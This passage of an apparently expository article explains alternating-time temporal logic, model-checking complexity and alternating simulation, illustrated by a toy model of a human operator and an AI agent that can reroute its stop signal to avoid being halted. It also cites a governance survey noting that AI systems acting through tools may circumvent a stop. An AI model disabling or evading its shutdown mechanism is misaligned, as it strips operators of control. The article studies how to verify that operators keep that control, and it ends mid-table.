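# Alternating-time temporal logic and which claims about strategic ability survive abstraction

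## What does it mean to say that someone can force an outcome?

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) is a formal language for stating what a player, or a group of players acting together, can bring about whatever the other players do. The players may be people, programs, processors on a network or simply "the environment". Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman first presented the logic at a conference in 1997 and gave it its standard form in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2002). Its main use is model checking, which automatically tests whether a finite model of a system satisfies a formula. A model small enough to check usually leaves out much of the real system, and a claim about who can do what may be true of the small model and false of a more detailed one. In 1998 Alur, Henzinger, Kupferman and Moshe Vardi introduced alternating simulation, a relation between two models under which claims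 of this kind carry over from one to the other.

Lawmakers have begun to write such claims into statutes. The EU AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk AI system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. He also points out that stopping an activity at one point may leave it running elsewhere, and that an AI system that acts through tools and credentials may circumvent an attempt to halt it.

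A stopping requirement can mean only that a halt is possible, meaning that some course of events ends with the system halted. It can also mean, more strongly, that the operator can force a halt, meaning that the operator has a way of acting that ends in a halt whatever the system does. If an AI agent can disconnect its own stop signal but might not do so, it meets the weaker requirement but not the stronger one.

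### States, runs and the two classical quantifiers

Temporal logic describes a system as a graph. Each node is a state, a snapshot of everything that matters for the question at hand, and each edge is a possible step. A run is an infinite sequence of states in which every state follows from the one before it by an edge. Atomic propositions are labels such as "halted", each of them true at some states and false at the rest. Four operators then describe what happens along a run:

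- X φ ("next"): φ holds at the next state.
- F φ ("eventually"): φ holds now or at some later state.
- G φ ("always"): φ holds now and at every later state.
- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ holds now or at some later state, and φ holds at every state before that.

Two of these are shorthand. F φ is the same as true U φ, and G φ is the same as ¬F ¬φ.

Linear-time temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed for computer systems in 1977, uses only these operators. A system satisfies an LTL formula if all its runs do, so LTL cannot express that something merely can happen. Computation tree logic (CTL), which Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson introduced in 1981, puts a quantifier in front of each temporal operator, either ∀ for "on all paths from here" or ∃ for "on some path from here". (Many authors write A and E instead, but in ATL the letter A stands for a group of players.) Laroussinie, in a survey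 of temporal logics for games, illustrates the difference with an alarm. The formula ∀G (problem → ∀F alarm) means that an alarm follows every problem. If ∃F replaces the inner ∀F, the formula means only that from every problem some run leads to an alarm, so the alarm might never sound.

### An operator, an agent and a stop signal

Take two players, a human operator (op) and an AI agent (agent), and four states:

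- r0: the agent is running and the stop signal is connected.
- r1: the agent is running and has rerouted the stop signal.
- p: a stop is pending.
- h: the agent has halted, permanently.

The only atomic proposition is "halted", which is true only at h. At r0 and r1, op chooses between stop and wait. The agent chooses between work and reroute at r0, and between work and restore at r1. Both players choose simultaneously, and their two choices together determine the next state. The unguarded and interlocked systems have the same states and moves but differ in where some moves lead.

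| State | op | agent | Next state, unguarded | Next state, interlocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r0 | stop | work | h | h |
| r0 | stop | reroute | r1 | p |
| r0 | wait | work | r0 | r0 |
| r0 | wait | reroute | r1 | r1 |
| r1 | stop | work | r1 | p |
| r1 | stop | restore | r0 | p |
| r1 | wait | work | r1 | r1 |
| r1 | wait | restore | r0 | r0 |
| p | any | any | h (no run from r0 or r1 gets to p) | h |
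| h | any | any | h | h |

Only three rows differ. In the unguarded system, a stop order that arrives just as the agent reroutes the signal is lost, and at r1 the operator's choice has no effect. The interlock gives the order a second path that the agent cannot reroute, so a stop order given at r1, or at the same time as the rerouting, leads to p and one step later to h.

In both systems a halt always remains possible. From r0 the pair (stop, work) leads to h. From r1 the agent can choose restore while op waits, which leads back to r0 and from there to h. The CTL formula ∀G ∃F halted, "at every state on every run, some run leads to a halt", is therefore true of both. The stronger formula ∀F halted, "every run reaches h", requires too much. It is false at r0 in both systems because op may wait forever while the agent works forever, and that run is not the interlock's fault, since op never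 chooses stop.

Some more elaborate CTL formulas do distinguish the two graphs, because only the interlocked one has a reachable non-h state from which every edge leads to h. These formulas capture a difference in the graphs' shape, but not whose choice leads to that state, which is what the strong reading of a stopping requirement is about.

### Keeping track of who chooses

Alur and colleagues therefore replace the plain graph with a concurrent game structure. It consists of

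- a finite set of players, numbered 1 to k;
- a finite set Q of states, with a list of the atomic propositions true at each;
- for each player a and state q, a number dₐ(q) ≥ 1 of moves available to a at q;
- a transition function δ, which for each state q and each combination of moves j₁, …, jₖ, one per player, gives exactly one next state δ(q, j₁, …, jₖ).

This definition assumes that every player always has a move, that any move open to one player can occur together with any move open to another, and that the players' choices together determine the next state. A modeller who wants to include a random fault or a slow network must therefore represent it as the choice of an additional player or use a probabilistic model. A plain state graph is the special case with a single player, who picks the next state. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logics* (2016), a textbook chapter, introduces the general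 case with two robots and a carriage that has three positions. One robot can push the carriage clockwise, the other can push it anticlockwise, and either can wait. Their two actions together determine where the carriage goes next.

What a player can force depends on the moves available as well as on the game's states and edges. Alur and colleagues show this with a process that controls a variable x and an environment that controls a variable y. The process may switch x from false to true at any step but can never switch it back. In one version of the game, the environment picks the next value of y, true or false. In the other, it has four moves, which set the next y to false, to true, to the next value of x, or to the opposite of that value. The two versions have the same states, edges and runs, so they satisfy the same CTL formulas. But the environment can keep x and y equal for ever only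 in the second version, because in the first it has to choose y without knowing whether the process is about to switch x.

### Strategies and what they guarantee

A strategy for a player is a rule that takes any finite history of states and returns one of the moves open to that player in the last of them. A coalition A is any set of players, possibly empty, and a strategy for A is one such rule for each member. Fix a state q and a strategy F_A for the coalition. The outcomes of F_A from q, written out(q, F_A), are all the runs that start at q and can arise when the members of A follow their rules while everyone else does anything at all. The central definition of ATL is then short. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ, "A can enforce ψ", is true at q if and only if

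there is a strategy F_A such that every run in out(q, F_A) satisfies ψ.

This idea already existed in social choice theory for a single round of play, where a coalition is alpha-effective for a set of states X if it can guarantee an outcome in X. *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic* (Pauly, 1999) builds a logic directly on this notion, and ATL extends the notion to infinite runs.

In the interlocked system, op can follow the rule "always stop". From r0, this strategy has two outcomes: r0, h, h, … if the agent works, and r0, p, h, h, … if it reroutes. From r1, the only outcome is r1, p, h, h, …. All three runs reach h within two steps, so ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted is true at r0 and r1. In the unguarded system, every strategy for op has r0, r1, r1, r1, … as a possible outcome from r0, because the agent can reroute at once and work from then on. This run never reaches h, so ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted is false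 at r0.

The definition does not depend on what the agent is trying to do. An agent with no tendency to reroute its stop signal would halt at the operator's first order even in the unguarded system, but the formula would still be false there because its truth depends on what the available moves permit. If the agent halts after a stop order in a thousand trials, each trial is a witness for ∃F halted, but the trials support ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted only to the extent that they cover everything the agent could have done instead.

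The definition assumes that a player sees the full current state. It also lets a strategy use the whole history of states, but Alur and colleagues note that for ATL over finite structures, a rule that looks only at the current state, such as "always stop", works just as well.

### Cooperation and opposition

The two CTL quantifiers are the extreme cases of ⟨⟨A⟩⟩. If A is empty, no player has committed to a strategy, so the outcomes are all runs from q and ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ means the same as ∀. If A contains every player, a strategy leaves a single run, so ⟨⟨all players⟩⟩ means the same as ∃. "A halt is possible" therefore means ⟨⟨op, agent⟩⟩F halted, which says that the operator and agent together can bring about a halt. This is a weak claim because it relies on the cooperation of the agent, which the stop is meant to restrain.

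Alur and colleagues make the same point about computer memory. Their example is the cache-coherence protocol of a multiprocessor system, Gigamax, whose designers had to rule out deadlock, a state in which some processor a can never again get access to a memory cell. Earlier work had expressed this requirement in CTL as

∀G (∃F read ∧ ∃F write).

This formula means that all the processors can always cooperate so that a eventually reads and eventually writes. Alur and colleagues call this *collaborative possibility*. They propose instead

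∀G (⟨⟨a⟩⟩F read ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F write),

which guarantees a its access whatever the other processors do, and they call this *adversarial possibility*. The CTL version is true of a protocol in which a neighbouring processor could lock a out for good and merely need not.

Adversarial claims about a component still hold when it becomes part of a larger system. If an engineer has shown ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F φ for component a, the result carries over to the larger system because the proof already covered every behaviour of the surroundings. If the engineer has shown only that a satisfies ∃F φ when considered with an arbitrary environment, the claim may fail in the larger system, since the other components may never behave in the way the proof relied on.

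The outer ∀G in the memory formula adds a requirement. In the halting example, ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted at r0 means that op can force a halt starting from r0, while ∀G ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted means that op keeps this ability at every state the system may reach. An interlock might work at r0 but not at r1, so that a stop order that coincides with the rerouting still leads to p, but the table at r1 is that of the unguarded system. At r0, op can force a halt by giving the order at once. If op waits while the agent reroutes, the system passes to r1, where op can no longer force a halt. This system satisfies ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted at r0 but not ∀G ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted, while the full interlock satisfies both. The claim that "human operators can always force a halt" needs the longer formula because it says "always".

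An operator should presumably also be able to leave the agent running. Perez treats a wrongful stop as a failure in its own right, since stopping even an escalator without cause can injure the people on it. In both example systems, ⟨⟨op⟩⟩G ¬halted is true at r0 because op can wait forever and no move of the agent leads to h by itself. At r0 in the interlocked system, op can therefore force a halt and can also prevent one forever. Alur and colleagues use the same pair of formulas in a model of a railway crossing. After a train has asked to enter, the controller can ensure that it is eventually granted entry and can also ensure that it never is.

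### What counts as a formula

An ATL formula is built from atomic propositions with "not" and "or", and with ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ placed directly in front of a single temporal operator:

⟨⟨A⟩⟩X φ, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G φ, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(φ U ψ),

where φ and ψ are ATL formulas again. ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F φ abbreviates ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(true U φ). Coalitions may change from one nested quantifier to the next, as in ∀G ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted, where the outer quantifier belongs to the empty coalition.

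ATL* lifts the restriction and allows any linear-time formula after ⟨⟨A⟩⟩. An example from Alur and colleagues is

⟨⟨a⟩⟩(FG ¬request ∨ GF grant),

which means that player a can enforce runs on which requests eventually cease or grants come infinitely often. ATL has no equivalent. The extra freedom makes formulas far more costly to check, and it also makes memory matter. For ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(F P₁ ∧ F P₂), "A can visit P₁ and can also visit P₂ on the same run", Laroussinie observes that A may have to make two different moves at the same crossroads, one on each visit, and a rule that looks only at the current state cannot do this.

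The original ATL grammar has no general way to express the operator "release", although CTL can express it without a separate symbol. The formula φ R ψ means that ψ holds up to and including the first state at which φ holds, and forever if φ never does. It is the natural form for a requirement such as "op can keep the agent in its sandbox until op has cleared it, and may never clear it", written ⟨⟨op⟩⟩(cleared R sandboxed). Along a single run, φ R ψ is equivalent to G ψ or ψ U (φ ∧ ψ). But A may have a strategy that leads to G ψ in some outcomes and ψ U (φ ∧ ψ) in others, depending on the opponents, without being able to guarantee either alone. In *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL*, Laroussinie, Markey and Oreiby (2008) proved that no formula of the original ATL is equivalent to ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(φ R ψ), and they recommend adding R to the grammar. Laroussinie's survey includes it.

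The interlocked system also shows this effect. By choosing stop at r0, op forces the next state to be h or p. Op cannot force h, since the agent may reroute, and cannot force p, since the agent may work. We therefore cannot split an "or" under ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ into two separate claims, as we can under ∃.

### Being able to enforce, and being unable to avoid

A safety case for a stop mechanism could argue that the agent cannot avoid a halt. ATL has a second quantifier for claims of this form. The formula ⟦A⟧ψ, read "A cannot avoid ψ", is short for ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩¬ψ, which means that the coalition A has no strategy that guarantees that ψ fails. In the unguarded system, ⟦agent⟧F halted is false at r0 because the strategy "reroute, then keep working" guarantees that no halt ever occurs. In the interlocked system, the formula is true.

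If op can enforce a halt, the agent cannot avoid one. Suppose op had a strategy that guarantees ψ and the agent had one that guarantees ¬ψ. If both played these strategies, the single resulting run would have to satisfy both ψ and ¬ψ, which is impossible. The same argument works for any coalition A and the players outside it, so ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ always implies that the other players cannot avoid ψ.

The converse fails, and Alur and colleagues give a small counterexample with two players, two moves each, and four successor states. Each player chooses 1 or 2, and a proposition is true at the next state if their choices match and false if they differ. To apply this to a halt, suppose an agent has two stop lines and at each step shuts one and leaves the other open. At the same moment, op sends a stop order down one line, and the agent halts if that line is open. Op cannot enforce a halt at the next step,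 because the agent may shut the line op uses. The agent cannot avoid a halt at the next step either, because op may use the line the agent leaves open. So ⟦agent⟧X halted is true and ⟨⟨op⟩⟩X halted is false.

Repeating the round changes neither result. For every strategy of op, there is a run on which the agent shuts the right line every time, so ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted remains false. For every strategy of the agent, there is a run on which op finds the open line at the first attempt, so ⟦agent⟧F halted remains true. An operator who picks lines at random would almost certainly get through eventually, but strategies in ATL contain no randomness, and a run counts against op however unlikely it is. A certificate that the agent cannot avoid a halt would be correct for this system, but it would not show that the operator can force one.

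A game is determined if one side or the other always has a winning strategy. Games with simultaneous moves need not be determined. Laroussinie gives the example of rock-paper-scissors, where neither player has a strategy that guarantees winning the next round or one that guarantees not losing it. The interlocked system has the same pattern at r0, where the four pairs of moves lead to four different states. Op cannot force the next state to be h or r1, and the agent cannot prevent it from being one of them.

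When players take turns, a coalition can force an outcome exactly when its opponents cannot prevent it. Alur and colleagues define a turn-based structure as one in which, at every state, only one player has more than one move. Consider a single step and a coalition A that wants φ. If the player to move belongs to A, either some successor satisfies φ and A can pick it, or none does and φ fails whatever anyone does. If the player to move is an opponent, either all successors satisfy φ, or the opponent can pick one that does not. So either A can force φ or its opponents can prevent it. For infinite runs, the same conclusion requires a theorem, which Alur and colleagues take from Büchi and Landweber (1969) and Gurevich and Harrington (1982). Over turn-based structures, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ is therefore equivalent to the claim that the other players cannot prevent ψ, in ATL* as well as ATL. Laroussinie and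 colleagues add that the release operator needs no symbol of its own in turn-based games, since it can be defined by what the opponents cannot enforce.

If the two-line stop is made turn-based, whether op can force a halt depends on who moves first. If op must send the order before the agent chooses which line to shut, the agent shuts the line op used and no halt occurs. If the agent must choose first and op can see which line is open, op halts the agent at once. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Dependent Strategies* (Newman, Gerding and colleagues, 2026) builds this dependence into the logic by attaching an order of play to each quantifier. In the paper's example, player b cannot enforce a win when all the players move at once, but can when b moves after a and knows a's choice. The paper proves that with any fixed order the game at each step is determined, and that a coalition never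 loses an ability when its members see more of the opponents' choices before moving.

Ordinary ATL makes the cautious assumption about the order of play. In the game Alur and colleagues use to explain ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, the coalition commits to its moves first in every round and the opponents then reply, so any ability the coalition has under this definition holds even if the opponents can see each move in advance. A modeller who instead lets op reply to the agent, perhaps because the operator's console displays the agent's last action, assumes that op has knowledge a real operator may get too late. The order of play does not affect whether op can force an eventual halt in the unguarded and interlocked systems. "Always stop" succeeds in the interlocked system even if the agent sees the stop order in advance. In the unguarded system, seeing the agent's choice first does not help the operator, because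 the stop order has no effect once the agent has rerouted the signal.

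## How is such a claim checked, and what does it cost?

Picking a strategy for op and listing its outcomes was enough for the four-state examples. This method can't show that op has no successful strategy, because there are infinitely many strategies to rule out. ATL model checkers instead work backwards from the goal and compute the set of all states where the formula is true.

They need one operation on sets of states. For a coalition A and a set of states ρ, Pre(A, ρ) is the set of states from which A can force the next state to lie in ρ. A state q belongs to it if and only if

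there are moves for the members of A such that, whatever moves the other players choose, δ(q, j₁, …, jₖ) ∈ ρ.

In the unguarded system, r0 is not in Pre(op, {h}), since stop leads to h if the agent works but to r1 if it reroutes. A CTL checker computing ∃F halted would add r0 at this point, because ∃ requires only one edge from r0 to h. Alur and colleagues kept the loops of the CTL algorithm and replaced only the ordinary predecessors with Pre.

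### Working backwards from the halt

To find where ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F φ is true, let Z₀ be the set of states that satisfy φ and repeat

Zᵢ₊₁ = Zᵢ ∪ Pre(A, Zᵢ)

until the set stops growing, which must happen because there are finitely many states. The final set is a fixed point: another round adds nothing. For ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted the rounds go as follows. The middle column is the system from the previous section whose interlock works at r0 but not at r1.

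| Round | Interlocked | Interlocked at r0 only | Unguarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | h | h | h |
| 1 | h, p | h, p | h, p |
| 2 | h, p, r0, r1 | h, p, r0 | h, p |
| 3 | no change | no change | no change |

State p joins in the first round because every pair of moves there leads to h. In the interlocked system, r0 and r1 join in the second round, since stop now leads into {h, p} whatever the agent does. In the unguarded system, neither ever joins. No run from r0 or r1 reaches p, so the algorithm finds that op cannot force a halt from any state that such a run visits before halting.

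The round in which a state joins is the number of steps op may need in the worst case. The computation therefore shows how quickly op can force a halt, as well as whether it can. In the interlocked system, op can do so within two steps from any state. The checker can also produce the strategy by recording, when each state joins, the move that put it there. That move leads only to states that joined earlier, so a player who follows the recorded moves gets closer to the goal at every step and never needs to remember the past. This is why rules that look only at the current state suffice for ATL.

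For ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G φ the set shrinks instead. It starts as the set of states that satisfy φ, and each round keeps only those from which A can force the next state to stay inside:

Zᵢ₊₁ = Z₀ ∩ Pre(A, Zᵢ).

To check ⟨⟨op⟩⟩G ¬halted on either system, the algorithm starts with the set {r0, r1, p}. It removes p because p leads to h, and keeps r0 and r1 because op can wait. For ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(φ U ψ), the algorithm starts with the states that satisfy ψ and grows the set as it does for F, but adds only states that satisfy φ.

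The checker evaluates nested formulas from the inside out. For ∀G ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted, it first computes the set in the table, then treats membership in that set as a new atomic proposition and runs the shrinking loop on it with the empty coalition. Pre(∅, ρ) contains the states whose successors all lie in ρ. In the system with the interlock at r0 only, the inner result is {h, p, r0}. The next round removes r0 because its successor r1 is outside this set, so the formula is false at r0.

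### An operator who never gets a turn

The tables give op a move at every step, but on a real machine a scheduler decides which process runs next, and the process that handles op's order may have to wait. Alur and colleagues model this by adding a player, the scheduler, who selects one of the other players at each step, and only the selected player's move counts.

Suppose the interlocked system runs in this way. A stop order then leads to h from r0 and to p from r1, but only when the scheduler selects op. The scheduler may select the agent forever, in which case no stop order takes effect. So ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted is false at r0, however well the interlock works.

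Fairness constraints exclude such runs. A constraint names a player and marks some of that player's moves at some of the states. It is *enabled* at a state with a marked move and *taken* at a step that a marked move can produce. There are two ways to read it:

- A run is weakly fair if the constraint is infinitely often not enabled or infinitely often taken. This excludes runs on which the constraint stays enabled from some point on and is never taken again.
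- A run is strongly fair if the constraint is enabled only finitely often or taken infinitely often. This also excludes runs on which it keeps becoming enabled, with interruptions, and is never taken again.

Under fairness, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ means that A has strategies that respect A's own constraints and lead to ψ on every fair outcome. The scheduler can select op at any step, so the two readings of the constraint "select op" are equivalent. With this constraint, op eventually gets a turn and orders a stop, so it can again force a halt. The two-step bound still does not hold, because fairness puts no limit on how long op waits. A deadline requires a model with time. Unfairness cannot be established from a log because, as Alur and colleagues note, every finite beginning of a run can be extended to a fair run. The evidence for fairness therefore has to come from the scheduler's design.

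The railway crossing example shows how strong and weak fairness differ. A train outside the gate may request entry. The controller can then grant the request, delay it, or deny it, which puts the train back where it started. Without fairness, the train cannot force its way in. Suppose a fairness constraint is placed on the controller's move "grant" in the state where a request is pending. Under strong fairness, the train can force entry by repeating its request after each denial, because a request is then pending infinitely often and the controller must eventually grant one. Under weak fairness, the train cannot force entry. The controller may deny every request, because each denial leads to a state with no request pending, where the constraint is not enabled. Weak fairness only stops the controller from delaying a single request forever.

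Strong fairness could even make ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted true for the unguarded stop signal. Suppose "work" is marked at r0 and "restore" at r1 for the agent. If op always orders a stop, the agent can neither stay at r1 forever nor reroute every time it returns to r0, so it eventually halts. Under weak fairness, the agent can still alternate between the two states forever. Engineers can build a fair scheduler, but these constraints are assumptions about what the agent will choose to do, and ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted was meant to hold without any such assumptions. A safety case that relies on fairness therefore has to state which player each constraint restricts.

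### What the check costs

Let m be the number of transitions, counted as combinations of moves and added up over all states, and let ℓ be the length of the formula. Alur and colleagues prove that ATL model checking takes time proportional to m · ℓ. The loops above don't guarantee this bound on their own, because they could take as many rounds as there are states, each with a pass through the whole table. To reach it, Alur and colleagues add a new state for each joint choice of moves by A. The coalition first picks one of these new states, and the opponents then pick the successor. Each step becomes two turns of a turn-based game, for which a linear-time method was already known.

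ATL model checking is also PTIME-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time, even when the formula is fixed. For a fixed CTL formula, the problem is in NLOGSPACE, a class believed to be smaller, because checking CTL only requires determining whether a path exists, without accounting for an opponent's choices as ATL does.

For ATL* the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the worst-case time grows like an exponential of an exponential. This is because ATL* can express program synthesis. In a model where the environment may supply any inputs and the system may produce any outputs, some program can achieve an LTL requirement ψ exactly when ⟨⟨system⟩⟩ψ is true, and researchers already knew that deciding this takes doubly exponential time. The growth comes from the length of the formula, and for formulas of bounded length the problem is PTIME-complete again. The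 claim ∀G ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted is in ATL, so checking it does not take doubly exponential time.

Checking a claim under fairness constraints is of intermediate difficulty. With w weak constraints, it takes time of order m² · w³ · ℓ, which is still polynomial. With strong constraints, the problem is PSPACE-complete, and the algorithm of Alur and colleagues takes time m^O(w) · ℓ, which is polynomial only if the number of constraints is bounded.

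### When the model is a program and not a table

Model checking takes time linear in the number of transitions, but that number can be exponential in the size of the description a modeller writes. Modellers usually describe a system by variables and rules, and n Boolean variables can give 2ⁿ states, so forty can give more than a trillion. The number of players matters too, since twenty players with two moves each have over a million combinations of moves at a single state. Laroussinie and colleagues studied models that list the states but replace the transition table with a sequence of if-then-else tests on the players' moves. For these models, ATL model checking is Δ₃ᵖ-complete. The class Δ₃ᵖ contains the problems solvable in polynomial time with an oracle (a subroutine whose answers each count as one step) for questions of the form "is there an x such that for all y …". Computing Pre even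 once requires answering such a question.

If variables describe the states as well, checking becomes harder still. In *On the Complexity of Practical ATL Model Checking*, van der Hoek, Lomuscio and Wooldridge (2006) studied systems written in the Simple Reactive Modules Language, a compact notation based on the input language of the model checker MOCHA. For these systems, model checking is EXP-complete for ATL, so it takes exponential time in the worst case. It is PSPACE-complete for Pauly's Coalition Logic, whose only temporal operator is X ("in the next state").

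For players who see only part of the state, the published classification was wrong until this year. Huang, Chen and Su claimed in 2015 that if such players choose by their current observation alone, without memory, checking either ATL or ATL* on compactly described systems is NEXP-complete. (With memory, the problem is in general undecidable.) NEXP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can guess and check in exponential time. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) shows errors in both halves of the proof. The proof of NEXP-hardness used a formula with a single X ("next") operator, for which the problem is only PSPACE-complete. The proof that the problem is in NEXP let the computation switch between "some" and "every" polynomially many times, which NEXP does not allow. The correct class is Pᴺᴱˣᴾ, polynomial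 time with an oracle for NEXP problems.

| Logic | What players see | States and transitions listed | Compact description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition Logic | everything | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
| ATL | everything | PTIME-complete | EXP-complete |
| ATL | part, no memory | Δ₂ᵖ-complete | Pᴺᴱˣᴾ-complete |
| ATL* | part, no memory | PSPACE-complete | Pᴺᴱˣᴾ-complete |
| SLK | part, no memory | PSPACE-complete | AEXP(poly)-complete |

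Δ₂ᵖ is polynomial time with an oracle for NP. SLK is a strategy logic with operators for knowledge, and AEXP(poly) allows exponential time with polynomially many switches between "some" and "every". The two rows with class Pᴺᴱˣᴾ assume that a coalition's strategy only has to work from the actual state. If it must also work from every state that a member of the coalition considers possible, even Coalition Logic is Pᴺᴱˣᴾ-complete for compact descriptions. Other researchers have had little time to check the new proofs, and He and colleagues acknowledge using a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to help with them.

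### What the tools manage

All these classes describe the worst case. *Easy Yet Hard*, an overview of complexity results for CTL and ATL, warns that they are often far from the difficulty users meet in practice, and that a different choice of setting can give a different result for the same problem. Tools exploit the gap by working with sets of states in symbolic form. They encode a set as a Boolean expression over the system's variables, usually stored as a binary decision diagram, a graph that merges repeated parts of the expression. In a turn-based game Pre then becomes a single expression,

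(own ∧ ∃X′ (R ∧ ρ′)) ∨ (¬own ∧ ∀X′ (R → ρ′)),

where "own" marks the states at which a member of A moves, R encodes the transitions, and X′ stands for the values of the variables after the step. The checker never lists the states one by one. For games with simultaneous moves, the form of Pre depends on the modelling language.

MOCHA, which Alur and colleagues helped to build, checks ATL in this way on models written as reactive modules. MCMAS is a later checker for ATL and for systems in which players see only part of the state. *ATL*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) presented the first dedicated tool for full ATL*. The first tests used runs that end after finitely many steps, with a counter that a coalition tries to drive to its maximum. The version that listed states explicitly took over 27 hours on a model with nearly 500,000 states. The symbolic version handled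 more than three million states in under an hour and a half, but a system with only 22 Boolean variables can have that many states.

Longer formulas stopped the tool much sooner. On a model of about a thousand states, the running time grew steadily up to eleven nested goals and exponentially from twelve. At nineteen, every program that translates formulas into automata ran out of resources. Checking infinite runs is harder still. In a test where processes compete for a shared resource, ATL*AS took 21 seconds on the model with six processes, which has only 257 states. MCMAS-SL[1G], an extension of MCMAS for a more expressive logic, took 60,851 seconds, or about 17 hours. With two processes, the older MCMAS-SL[1G] was faster.

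Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli also modelled an attack on five servers, with one attacker and two defenders who share a budget. Checks on models with over a million states finished in under an hour. They repeated the check with different budgets to find the smallest one with which the defenders can guarantee that the server named in the formula ends up uncompromised. It was between 10 and 14 units, depending on the rule by which defenders judge a server suspicious. Real defenders see only part of what happens. The model approximates this by limiting which actions are available at each level of suspicion, but the strategies may still depend on the full state, so defenders who have to act on what they observe could need a larger budget.

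## What is alternating simulation, and what does it guarantee?

Checking a smaller model can avoid these difficulties. For the stop signal, an engineer might merge r0 and r1 into one state, "running", and show that op can force a halt in the merged model. Op can then also force a halt in the detailed system if there is an alternating simulation from the merged model to the detailed one.

### Why ordinary simulation fails for open systems

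Simulation, the usual way to compare two models, goes back to Robin Milner in 1971. A simulation from M to N is a set of pairs (u, v), where u is a state of M and v is a state of N. The two states in a pair have the same labels, and for every step from u to some u′ there is a step from v to some v′ such that (u′, v′) is also in the set. Typically M is an implementation and N is its specification, and the simulation shows that the implementation does nothing the specification rules out.

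That is not enough for an open system, which interacts with an environment. Suppose the interlocked system is the specification and a supplier delivers a version whose console offers op only the move wait. The delivered system can step from r0 to r0 or r1, and from r1 to r1 or r0. The specification has all four steps, so the delivered system passes the test even though nobody can halt it.

*Alternating Refinement Relations* (Alur, Henzinger and colleagues, 1998) starts from the problem that a component can appear to refine its specification by constraining its environment, for example by refusing some of its inputs. Earlier remedies, such as ready simulation and failures containment, required the component to allow everything the environment might do, so any assumption about the environment had to go into the component's own model. Alur and colleagues instead model the environment as a separate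 player and define refinement for a chosen set of players "without constraining" the others.

Reversing the direction of ordinary simulation would correctly rule out the delivered system, because the specification's step to h has no counterpart there. But a simulation from the specification to the implementation guarantees only that whatever can happen in the specification can also happen in the implementation. It preserves claims with ∃, which may depend on the agent's cooperation.

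### The definition

Let M and N be concurrent game structures with the same players and the same atomic propositions, and let A be a coalition. A "move of A" is one move for each of its members. A set S of pairs (u, v) is an A-simulation from M to N if every pair in S meets two conditions:

1. The same propositions are true at u and v.
2. For every move a of A at u there is a move a′ of A at v such that, for every move b′ of the other players at v, there is a move b of the other players at u with (δ_M(u, a, b), δ_N(v, a′, b′)) ∈ S.

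The second condition has the quantifier pattern

∀a ∃a′ ∀b′ ∃b.

This version, with named moves, follows *Faster Algorithms for Alternating Refinement Relations* (Chatterjee, Chaubal and Kamath, 2012). The 1998 paper used an older kind of model, in which each player chooses a set of states and the next state is the only one in all the chosen sets. N A-simulates M if some A-simulation contains the pair of initial states.

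A move a by A in M limits the next state to a set, and the other players decide which state in that set occurs. *Characterising Probabilistic Alternating Simulation for Concurrent Games* (Zhang and Pang, 2019) explains that the matching move a′ in N must be at least as restrictive. Every state that can follow a′ in N must have a related state that can follow a in M. The reverse is not required, so M may contain outcomes that never occur in N.

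Alur and colleagues also describe the relation as a game. An antagonist tries to show that N does not match M, and a protagonist tries to keep the match going. From a pair (u, v), each round has four steps:

1. The antagonist chooses a move for A at u in M.
2. The protagonist chooses a move for A at v in N.
3. The antagonist chooses a move for the other players in N, which fixes the next state of N.
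4. The protagonist chooses a move for the other players in M, which fixes the next state of M. The labels of the two new states must agree.

The antagonist wins if the protagonist cannot complete a round, and the protagonist wins if the game goes on forever. Demangeon, Dima and Varacca (2023) formalized the game in *Observational Preorders for Alternating Transition Systems*, for a slightly more general relation between labels. They proved that a simulation exists exactly when the protagonist has a winning strategy, and that the protagonist can then win without remembering earlier rounds.

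Alternating simulation reduces to ordinary simulation when A contains every player or none. If A contains every player, steps 3 and 4 are empty, and the simulation runs from M to N. If A is empty, steps 1 and 2 are empty, and the simulation runs from N to M.

Between these extremes, the relation can distinguish models with identical graphs. In an example from the 1998 paper, process a sets a variable x and process b sets a variable y. Both variables start false and stay true once they become true. In a variant, b chooses the next values of both variables as long as both are false. The two systems have the same states and the same runs. The variant {b}-simulates the original because b can still do everything it could do before. It does not {a}-simulate the original, because a can keep x false at the first step in the original but cannot stop b from making x true in the variant.

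### The stop signal with three states

The abstract model of the stop signal has three states: R (running), P (a stop is pending) and H (halted). Only H has the label "halted". At R, the agent has two moves, allow and delay, which matter only if op orders a stop.

| State | op | agent | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | wait | any | R |
| R | stop | allow | H |
| R | stop | delay | P |
| P | any | any | H |
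| H | any | any | H |

R stands for both r0 and r1, P for p, and H for h. The candidate for an {op}-simulation from this model to the interlocked system is therefore

S = {(R, r0), (R, r1), (P, p), (H, h)}.

The labels agree in all four pairs. The next table covers the second condition, and each row shows one round of the game with the four steps in order. The protagonist always answers op's move with the move of the same name.

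| Pair | op, abstract | op, interlocked | agent, interlocked | agent, abstract | Next pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (R, r0) | wait | wait | work | either | (R, r0) |
| (R, r0) | wait | wait | reroute | either | (R, r1) |
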